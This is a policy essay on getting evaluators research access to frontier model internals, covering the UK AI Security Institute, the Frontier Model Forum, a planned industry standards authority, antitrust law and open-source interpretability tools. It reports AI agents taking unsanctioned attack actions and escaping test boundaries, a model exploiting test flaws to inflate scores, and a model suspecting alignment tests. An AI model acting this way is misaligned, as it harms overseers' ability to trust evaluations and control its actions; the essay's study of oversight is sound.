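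Events that autumn had just shown the weakness of the arrangement. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had not submitted one, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in October that the US had reversed its position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

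In July, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) described a briefing at which researchers warned MPs not to count on continued access to the most advanced systems. A common interface would not have helped in September, because the obstacle was a request from the developers' own government.

The British government has sent mixed signals about changing the law. In August its AI minister defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. In the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their systems.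 Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details left to later regulations. A power to investigate incidents would be a poor basis for routine research access.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that the UK could lose access to foreign technology if it made rules on its own.

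### Whether dependence softens the Institute's demands

Reynolds's argument shows that fear of losing access already influences what the British government will require of developers. It is less clear whether the same fear influences the Institute, which depends more directly on those developers' goodwill.

The Institute is gentle with companies in some of its publications. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents aggregated results from the Institute's first two years of testing. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that protection varies across companies and that the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. Aggregating the results makes it harder for readers to tell which companies' safeguards are weak, but the Institute might also have done it to avoid helping attackers.

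The AI Security Institute's other publications do not look timid. On 28 September, while the American request still stood, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. eWeek reports that in the summer the Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of a cyber test with agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Some of the agents had crossed the boundaries of the test and reached real systems. The Institute named the models even though the incident also embarrassed the Institute itself. It has since tightened the security of its evaluations and says that work remains. A developer would reasonably want that work finished before letting the Institute hold activations from a secret model.

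Companies also act on what the Institute finds. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's staff of about 100 found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and that companies try to fix the problems and report back. According to CEPA, the Institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model.

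The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, credits the AI Security Institute (AISI) with world-class technical capacity. But its July report also found that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation and is disconnected from regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them, according to MLex's summary in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. This criticism concerns what happens after AISI finds a problem, and it doesn't establish that AISI asks for too little.

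The evidence therefore suggests that the Institute's dependence on developers has not softened its findings much. It doesn't show whether dependence has softened the Institute's demands for access, because the Institute makes those in private. A developer's willingness to accept criticism is also weak evidence that it would accept a research interface, since fixing a flaw improves its own product while an interface mainly benefits others. The Institute could make its position easier to judge by publishing what access it requests and receives for each evaluation.

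### The international network

The Institute could also join other governments in pressing for an interface. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The US Center founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

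In February 2026 the network published key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which software runs and grades with little human involvement. Members had discussed the subject with people from industry and technical organisations in San Diego the previous December. The text came out about two months after that meeting, far faster than any ISO route would allow. But NIST calls the consensus preliminary, and agreeing on good practice is easier than agreeing on a file format that has to work on real models.

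An interface profile might suit the network better than a full specification. A profile is a short document that picks one option wherever a specification allows several. It could, for example, let an evaluator request the residual stream at any layer for every token of a prompt, at 16 bits per number, and require the reply to identify the exact model version. Members that already use Inspect could try out a profile based on vLLM-Lens with fairly little effort. They could then write it into their agreements with developers, who would receive one technical request instead of a different one from each government.

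Nothing in NIST's announcement suggests that the network can bind its members, let alone companies. The announcement also doesn't describe a vote, an appeal or a public comment period, so a profile would count as a specification rather than a standard. Academics and independent evaluators, who would be among the main users of the interface, would have a say only if the members invited them.

American influence is a further difficulty. NIST says the consensus reflects much of the Center's work, and that the Center will keep using the network to advocate for US interests. If Washington opposed a profile, the other members could adopt it without the US, but judging by what happened in September, at least one American developer would probably follow the White House. The UK has looked for partners elsewhere. In April its technology secretary spoke of working with "middle powers" such as France,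 Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that the UK planned to use the institutes' July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the Institute, told CEPA that no single outside evaluator was likely to set global standards. A profile backed by several governments would have a better chance, and any SC 42 member's national standards body could later propose it to that committee as a finished text. The Institute would first need a developer to run the calls on a closed model, because every published trial of vLLM-Lens has used a model whose weights anyone can download.

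## The Frontier Model Forum and the developers' planned standards authority

Only the developer of a closed model can install new code on the servers that run it, so any trial of a research interface there needs the developer's consent. The leading developers could agree to give it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 to work on the safety and security of frontier models. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also began planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set common rules for testing models before release. Developers would be writing rules for themselves in either body.

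### Who runs the Forum and how it writes

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, member firms must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The first condition rules out most evaluators and universities. The report lists six board members, one each from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of them work in policy, public affairs or responsible AI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer has a seat.

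Companies that build or deploy frontier models hold every seat, so the Forum falls far short of the balance set out in Circular A-119. Any document it approved on research interfaces would be a specification, whatever the Forum called it.

The Forum describes itself as "industry-supported" but does not publish how much each company pays. It had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is less than a third of the US Center's budget. The Forum can afford only a small staff, so much of the technical knowledge in its documents has to come from its members' employees.

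The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million grant fund financed by the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. It took over the fund after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. An earlier grant helped the non-profit SecureBio build a test of whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The grants pay for useful research, but some of the people the Forum funds would also use a research interface and might object to its terms. Nothing in the annual report suggests that a grant has kept anyone from objecting. It would still be sensible to ask how many of the outside experts consulted on an access document had received a grant.

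The Forum produces its documents through four workstreams, which cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. For biology, the Forum held regular meetings of members' staff and outside experts, which informed three short briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. Its longer technical reports mostly describe what members already do or are considering, and the Forum invites comments by email after publication. It does not describe a public draft, a vote or an appeal as part of its process.

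Three briefs in six months is fast compared with SC 42, whose quickest project in the record examined earlier took 33 months. But much of that speed comes from the type of document, because writing down what six companies already think is easier than getting them to change their software.

### What the members could do that others can't

The members' engineers know how their serving software batches requests, when it switches to a quantized copy, and how much slower it runs with hooks attached. Outsiders can only estimate these things. A member's engineers could also build the faster extraction method that McCann-Sayles and Verma suggested and time it on the company's own system without outside permission. SC 42's experts and the staff of the two government institutes would need the company's permission to do the same.

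Members can also implement whatever they agree on. If the six companies on the board agreed to expose the residual stream, count layers the same way and use a 16-bit format, each could offer the resulting interface to a few evaluators as soon as its engineers had written the code. The agreement would cover several of the most capable closed models without requiring a law or an international ballot.

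The closest precedent is an agreement the member firms signed in March 2025, less than two years after the Forum began. It commits them to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Rival companies can therefore negotiate terms for exchanging sensitive material. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because every member gains from hearing about an attack before it suffers the same one, while most of the benefit of a research interface goes to the evaluator and the burden falls on the developer.

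The Forum's members have made no such commitment to its technical reports, so a member can ignore a report without breaking any agreement. The Forum acknowledges that its members often differ in their aims and methods for outside assessments. It has considerable power to get an interface adopted, but has not yet used that power for an interface that gives access to model internals.

### What the developers' documents offer an evaluator

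The Forum's fullest treatment of outside testing is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published that August. It gives outside assessors three possible functions:

- confirmation, in which they repeat the developer's tests, review its methods or check its reasoning
- robustness, in which they apply their own methods or attack the model's safeguards
- supplementation, in which they lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks

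The developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them, considering the model, the risk and the assessors' qualifications. Assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and training data and weights should be protected. For tests that assessors design themselves, the Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with less safety training may help. This access is roughly AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

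The Forum does not mention activations or gradients here. The omission is odd where the Forum cites Apollo Research's tests for scheming as an example of useful outside work and notes that interpretability research informs those tests, because an evaluator can't do much interpretability work on a closed model through prompts and documents.

The Forum is right to follow the ordinary security practice of giving people no more information than they need, but the developer also decides what they need. If the evaluator asks for layer 40 for every token of 1,000 prompts, Developer B could reply that the last token of each prompt is enough, and it would be following the report. The evaluator might know that its probe needs the other tokens, but it would have nobody to take the dispute to.

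The Forum is equally cautious about publication. It wants assessors to document their methods and report results fully, but it says the purpose is to inform the developer's decisions. It expects assessors to follow confidentiality agreements and gives them no right to publish. It lists protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercial secrets as unfinished work. One of its biology briefs goes further and sorts results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those to keep private, but that scheme reflects the member firms' own early thinking.

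The Forum does say that it is describing current practice, not prescribing a standard. Its list of unfinished work includes a problem that a standard would solve, which is that assessors structure their work so differently that their results are hard to compare. The list also includes clear guidelines on which access suits which assessment. The report came out five months before the AL1 to AL3 scale, so a revision could adopt or reject those levels item by item.

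OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is more specific, though it mainly covers what evaluators should disclose. OpenAI sensibly wants every report to state what claim the test supports, which system and safeguards the evaluator tested, how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how the evaluator checked for misleading scores. In one example, an initial estimate was that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR reviewed the successes, removed those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, and cut the estimate to about six hours.

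The playbook puts few duties on developers to match those it puts on evaluators. For instance, an evaluator has to name the exact model it tested, but Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders have few ways to tell when a provider has swapped one version for another. The disclosure rule would work much better if the developer also had to certify which version answered each request.

OpenAI says it gives evaluators reasoning traces, the written record of a model's intermediate reasoning, when they need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or awareness of being tested. METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5. In one example from OpenAI, Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly and would have passed on its answers alone. But its traces showed moderate or stronger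 signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control condition.

That result is a good reason to look beyond outputs. The same reasoning applies to activations, because a model might not write down everything that affects its answer, but OpenAI does not make that argument. It also leaves for later work the question of how to evaluate misalignment, the subject for which evaluators most want access to internals.

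| Question | Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what access is sufficient? | The developer | No decision-maker named. OpenAI shares extra material "where they are needed" |
| Do evaluators get internals? | No mention of activations or gradients | Reasoning traces for some tests, with no mention of activations or gradients |
| Who controls publication? | No right to publish, and confidentiality agreements apply | Detailed reports, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", with nobody named to judge those concerns |

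AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the natural document to compare with these because evaluators have the opposite interest. Anyone choosing between the two forums should check each clause of AEF-1 against the same three questions. A rule that let evaluators alone decide how much access was enough would be as one-sided as the developers' version, and a developer worried about theft would have good reason to refuse it. A better answer to the first question would be to name someone outside both groups to settle disagreements within a fixed time.

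OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because a bare connection to the model can make it look weaker than it is in real use. But de facto standards begin this way, and Inspect spread in much the same way. Unlike Inspect, which a government institute owns, Codex belongs to the company being tested.

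### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for a new body began on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for an American standards body that would decide which models count as frontier models, write the tests for them and help government agencies run those tests. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the US. Industry would provide most of the money.

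Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the standards body to be "federally overseen". He told Axios that its board would have an independent majority and that he hoped it would be at work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans at about the same time. According to Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026), the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency that could block unsafe models.

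OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had started talking before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was developing Hassabis's idea with the other two companies, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

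On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the companies would now go ahead without the federal oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that the name was tentative and that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

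The fullest retelling is in Chinese. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the companies had hoped for a joint body with the government, and the White House had drafted an executive order. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objected publicly to new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The authority's planned tasks were:

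- supporting third-party tests before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with the US Center. It had also not settled the authority's membership. The planners did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to face the first round of assessments, though these developers could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. The people under discussion for senior posts included the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a possible science adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

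As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the authority had launched, and no published charter, board or duty to give outsiders access. All the details come from anonymous sources who described the plan in September, and the companies may have changed it since.

Two of the planned tasks would affect research interfaces even if the authority never wrote a standard for them. Rules for third-party testing could limit what testers may see, and certification could decide who counts as a tester. If developers opened their interfaces only to certified auditors, the authority would control who gets access. A university laboratory that couldn't afford certification would be excluded, and an evaluator whose last report had embarrassed a member might be too.

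Hassabis's July text gives some idea of what the planners had in mind about internals. It proposes looking for signs of deception and making sure that models produce reasoning people can read, but it does not mention activations. It calls for an ecosystem of third-party auditors but does not provide for academics who want to study a model for their own purposes.

### How FINRA works and where the comparison fails

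The model for the new authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that writes rules for American brokerages, checks whether they comply, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Much of FINRA's force comes from a law and from a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so it is not purely self-regulation.

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. When FINRA wants to change a rule, it files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. FINRA's board must include more public governors than industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that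 critics worry the public governors' interests can shift over time. Former AI chiefs from the National Security Agency and NIST helped write the piece.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal in July | The plan reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Voluntary at first, with tests compulsory later | Undecided |
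| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority | Candidates for senior posts under discussion |
| Right to inspect | Members must hand over records when asked | Developers share models before release | Not set out |

The new authority could adopt a rule that lets developers return only the last token's activations. If FINRA proposed a rule equally convenient for brokerages, the SEC would publish it, investors could object, and the SEC could reject it. The new authority would have no supervisor, so evaluators could take their objections only to the companies that had written the rule. A developer that disliked a stricter rule could leave, and no law would stop it from selling its models, whereas a brokerage expelled from FINRA usually can't keep dealing with the public.

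The number of members matters too. FINRA draws its fees from thousands of brokerages, so it can discipline one without endangering its budget. If three developers shared the new authority's costs equally, losing one would cut its income by a third, so it would find it hard to insist on anything that one of them seriously opposed.

Even a faithful copy of FINRA would be only partly useful for research access. FINRA examines its members' records but does not open them to academics. The staff of an equivalent AI body would look inside models, which is valuable, but a doctoral student with a new kind of probe would still have to get access from someone else. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset, whereas tests of frontier models soon would. That would give the government a reason to restrict what anyone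 published.

A weak regulator might approve whatever the industry sent it, but public supervision would at least give evaluators an official to persuade and a public record to cite. Without that supervision, the developers' planned authority would resemble FINRA mostly in who pays for it.

### Should the companies write their own rules?

The main objection is that developers gain when oversight is light, so they shouldn't decide how much of it there is. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making these choices in private, and that their financial and political incentives all favour going faster. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted federal regulation immediately.

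Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a different complaint, accusing the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but questions who should draft them, who else has a say and which companies benefit. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so it has its own reasons to dislike their rules. Both complaints could be true of the same interface standard if it gave evaluators very little access while requiring confidential hardware that smaller developers couldn't afford.

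The Council on Foreign Relations compares the funding arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It proposes that no AI company pay for the work of defining what "safe" or "tested" means, but that companies could pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

This would suit a research interface. A foundation or government could pay the people who decide what an evaluator is entitled to request, while developers paid for the code and servers to answer those requests. The drafters would still depend on developers to tell them how much the calls cost to run, but they could check those claims against public tests on open models, such as those of vLLM-Lens.

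The developers have several replies. Hassabis argues that the body would need a lot of money, probably mostly from industry, to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale computing. The July proposal was also meant to limit the companies' control through an independent board majority and secret tests that the body would eventually write without the laboratories' help. The companies can also reasonably say that they asked for federal oversight and didn't get it. President Trump has called on the industry to police itself, and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes the idea's warm reception among founders and investors in San Francisco.

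That last reply is the most persuasive. If the US government will not supervise a standards body, the realistic alternative to developers' rules for pre-release testing may be no common rules, which could be worse. The reply is less persuasive for research interfaces, because the British institute has already published working code that evaluators and academics could turn into a draft specification without waiting for the US government. Developers are needed to run the interface, but others can decide what evaluators should be able to request through it.

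The companies could also pay for nearly all the engineers and computers and still let an independent panel rule on disputes over access, such as whether the last token is enough. Refusing would suggest that they wanted control as well as competence. According to 李, a former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work took the wearier view that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

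### What competition law allows

Agreements among rivals also raise an antitrust problem, because American law forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against its harms, but they treat price-fixing as illegal whatever its benefits.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on a suit already alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers. The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the Trump administration thinks they want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies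 asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

All of this concerns a joint slowdown, which would directly reduce what customers can buy. A research interface is a much easier case under antitrust law. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, which discusses private standard-setting for AI, the leading antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) notes that many organisations already set standards in advance for things like building materials. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. But in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust*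 (2026), was still asking contributors whether existing principles were enough or companies needed clearer guidance.

The legal risk would depend on what the developers agreed. These examples run roughly from the safest to the most dangerous:

1. A shared way to count layers and encode numbers. This makes results comparable and has little effect on competition.
2. A minimum level of access that every member offers. Each company can still offer more, though an expensive minimum could burden smaller rivals.
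3. A maximum level of access. A promise to return no more than the last token's activations would stop any member from winning trust by being more open.
4. A common price for access, or a joint refusal to deal with a particular evaluator. These resemble price-fixing and a boycott, which courts treat most harshly.

Developers should therefore agree on minimums and let each company decide how much more to offer. This would also be better for evaluators, because a developer that offered more could show the others what is possible.

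The 2004 law that AMTSO and Symantec invoked would do little for the companies, because it protects the standards organisation and not the firms that take part in it. Even that protection applies only if the organisation has the five attributes that Circular A-119 requires. A body run by three developers alone would probably fail the balance requirement. Giving evaluators, academics and smaller developers real votes would improve its legal position as well as its legitimacy. The companies probably don't need an exemption for a shared number format, and the debate over one is a poor reason to delay.

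## Open-source communities

A developer has to run a research interface on its own servers, but someone else can write the software. Academics, volunteers and company researchers already publish free software for reading the activations of open models. One such project aimed from the start to define a research interface.

### How shared code becomes a specification

An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to read, change and reuse. Its maintainers control the official copy. Other people propose changes by editing their own copy and asking the maintainers to merge them, usually in public. For example, *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) invites outsiders to extend its tool with new ways of capturing model internals, but asks them to consult the maintainers before changing the core files. Maintainers bundle the changes they accept into numbered releases. Anyone who disagrees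 with a decision can fork the project, which means copying it and developing the copy separately.

An open-source tool's code gradually becomes a specification as other projects depend on how it behaves. *Interpreto* (2025) describes a library that explains models' predictions and requires a tool called NNsight. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a library that looks for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and builds on another tool, TransformerLens. If NNsight's maintainers renamed a function that Interpreto uses, Interpreto's maintainers would have to change their code.

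Maintainers can also change a definition without meaning to. Many of these tools rely on Hugging Face's Transformers library. From version 4.54, the layers of some models returned their activations as a single array instead of an array inside a bundle. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments. A program that took the first item in the bundle would get the activations for only the first prompt, with no error message.

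### The intervention graph

NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, is a service that runs NNsight experiments on large open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) cites Bucknall and Trager's call for a research API and aims to meet it by defining a "technical standard". The result is a specification rather than a standard, because no recognised body has approved it.

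Their central idea is the intervention graph, a description of an experiment that a program can store, send and run on someone else's model. The evaluator could use one to apply its probe at layer 40.

1. The evaluator writes the experiment in ordinary Python, inside a marked block. The code takes layer 40's output, applies the probe and marks the score for saving.
2. At the end of the block, NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and the values that pass between them. The model has not run yet.
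3. NNsight sends the graph to the host, which already has the model loaded. The host accepts only operations on a list of permitted ones.
4. The host runs the model and the graph together.
5. The host returns only the values that the evaluator marked for saving.

Two kinds of link join the graph to the model. A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment to an operation in the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can therefore use layer 10's output to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run, because layer 20's output doesn't exist yet when layer 10 runs.

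In the paper's example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10. The model then produces "lie" as the next word. The same few lines of code work on a laptop or, with one extra setting, on NDIF.

Running the experiment on the host greatly reduces the data that has to leave it. In the earlier example, the full activations for 1,000 prompts were 3.2 gigabytes. If the host applies the probe and returns one 16-bit score per prompt, the reply is 2 kilobytes. The evaluator could use the same graph format whether or not the developer let activations leave the host.

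NNsight has since changed. Its November 2026 documentation describes running the researcher's Python code itself in step with the model. This is more flexible for researchers, but a company's security staff would find a list of permitted operations easier to check than a program. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made a similar point about Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for inspecting models, which runs arbitrary code and so can't safely let several users share one copy of a model. A body that wanted to standardize the 2024 graph would need to specify it separately from the current software.

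### What a closed developer would have to change

NDIF offers no closed models, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. They consider it technically feasible for companies to host the system without giving up their secrets, and encourage them to do so. A developer would have to make several changes:

- Connect the interface to its own serving software. NNsight works with models written in PyTorch, so a developer that uses another framework, such as Google's JAX, would have to write its own version.
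- Hide the design of the model. NNsight normally lets a researcher print a model's structure and look inside the code of its parts. The developer could instead offer a short list of named places to read from.
- Block access to the weights. NDIF already does this, and lets researchers simulate a change to a weight without touching it.
- Limit how much data can leave.
- Report the exact model version and any hidden instructions with every reply, because the graph format alone does not guarantee either.

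In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, one of NNsight's authors, proposes protecting the weights by limiting total downloads so tightly that stealing a model would take months or years. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 200 days, and the host would have time to notice. One evaluator's 3.2-gigabyte request would use about a third of a day's allowance. The cap would not prevent smaller leaks, such as the model's width.

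Bau also suggests in the memo that neutral organisations could host models for developers that don't want to run the service themselves. Bau expects the standards that NDIF develops on open models to form the basis for later safety audits. Neutral hosting seems less likely for a frontier model, because the developer would have to give the weights to another organisation. A developer that ran the interface itself would keep the weights, but evaluators would have to trust it to run the right model.

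### Three other tools

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the largest release so far of TransformerLens, one of the most widely used interpretability libraries. Earlier versions rebuilt each model inside the library, so supporting each new architecture took a lot of work and could introduce errors. Version 3.0 keeps the original Hugging Face model and uses a small adapter to add uniform hook names.

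IBM Research started vLLM Hook, according to the project's page, *vLLM.hook*. It lets vLLM users access a model's internals, as the UK institute's vLLM-Lens does. IBM's tool is partly for companies that want to monitor their own models, for example to catch malicious instructions hidden in a document.

Interp-engine is the newest of the three. Lin (2026) describes it in *Introducing* as the software behind Neuronpedia, a website where people explore and alter models' internal features.

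| Tool | What it exposes | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3.0 (April 2026) | Uniform hook points in 48 model architectures | Jonah Larson is the primary maintainer, with outside contributors |
| vLLM Hook v1 (November 2026) | Hidden states, the query and key values behind attention, and steering | Three named maintainers, with eight community contributors |
| interp-engine v1 (August 2026) | 34 standardized points for reading and changing values | Neuronpedia, which depends on it for its own site |

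vLLM Hook weakens one of the developers' objections, the slowdown from switching off the recording of instructions. Version 1 builds the copying step into the recording, so it can stay on, and Ko and colleagues describe the remaining cost as small. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% with another new library, DMI-Lib. These are the developers' own results for their own tools, but two teams reached them in different ways. A company that refused access in 2027 because it was too slow would need to explain why neither method worked on its system.

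### Whether the field is converging

Here is how a researcher would refer to the residual stream after layer 40 in different tools:

| Tool | Name |
|---|---|
| NNsight, on a Llama model | `model.model.layers[40].output` |
| NNsight, on a GPT-2 model | `model.transformer.h[40].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[40]` |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | `blocks.40.hook_out` |
| interp-engine | the point `resid_post` at layer 40 |

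The tools let researchers read the same parts of a model but use different names for them. Dumas addressed part of this problem with nnterp, a thin layer over NNsight that gives the same names to the parts of more than 50 model variants. In its NNsight release notes, NDIF (2026) also credits Dumas with fixes to NNsight itself, an example of how someone outside a project can influence it by contributing to it.

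New tools still keep appearing. DMI-Lib came out in May 2026. *OrigaMI* (2026) introduced a serving system designed around interpretability in July, and interp-engine came out in August. *MURANO* (2026), which describes a system for building reproducible experiments, distinguishes at least four existing ways of reaching a model's internals.

Open-source tools are converging on the same underlying software. TransformerLens now wraps original Hugging Face models, as NNsight already did. vLLM Hook, vLLM-Lens and interp-engine all build on vLLM, and NNsight supports it too. The remaining differences are mostly in names and calls, which a short shared list could standardize. But the maintainers have little reason to write one because each tool works well enough for its own users. A government institute or a funder could pay someone to write it.

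Neuronpedia has also compared interp-engine's output with that of other tools on more than 50 models, and Lin reports that this exposed errors in some of those tools. The same method could become a conformance test for a closed developer's research interface. The developer would load an open model behind the interface, and an evaluator would check that it returned the same activations as the evaluator's own copy of the model. This would reveal nothing about the developer's secret model, but it would not prove that the developer later ran the secret model faithfully.

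### What the double-blind pilot tested

An open-source tool has already reached a closed model, but for a different purpose. OpenMined's PySyft, which lets organisations run a joint computation without showing each other their data, ran the August 2026 double-blind evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. OpenMined lists four other participants:

| Participant | Role | What it could not see |
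|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the model | The evaluators' prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI | Ran the first evaluation | The model's weights |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | Ran the second, with its own private prompts | The model's weights |
| MLCommons | Supplied unreleased prompts from its safety benchmark for AVERI's test | Not applicable |

Each side submitted its code and data, and the protected hardware ran them only after both sides had approved. Google would not normally show an evaluator the code that runs its model, so the designers split code into small pieces and let the owner hide some of them, provided the hidden pieces could call only approved operations with no network access. An evaluator could then approve code it couldn't read, knowing the code could not send out the evaluator's prompts.

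The pilot didn't fully meet that design, according to the summary of its technical report in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Some of Google's code still couldn't be checked in this way, and AVERI agreed to proceed anyway. Google's own services also verified the hardware's report of what had run, so the evaluators still had to partly trust Google. The model fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models. AVERI graded its results and reported them to Google in confidence, and no scores were published.

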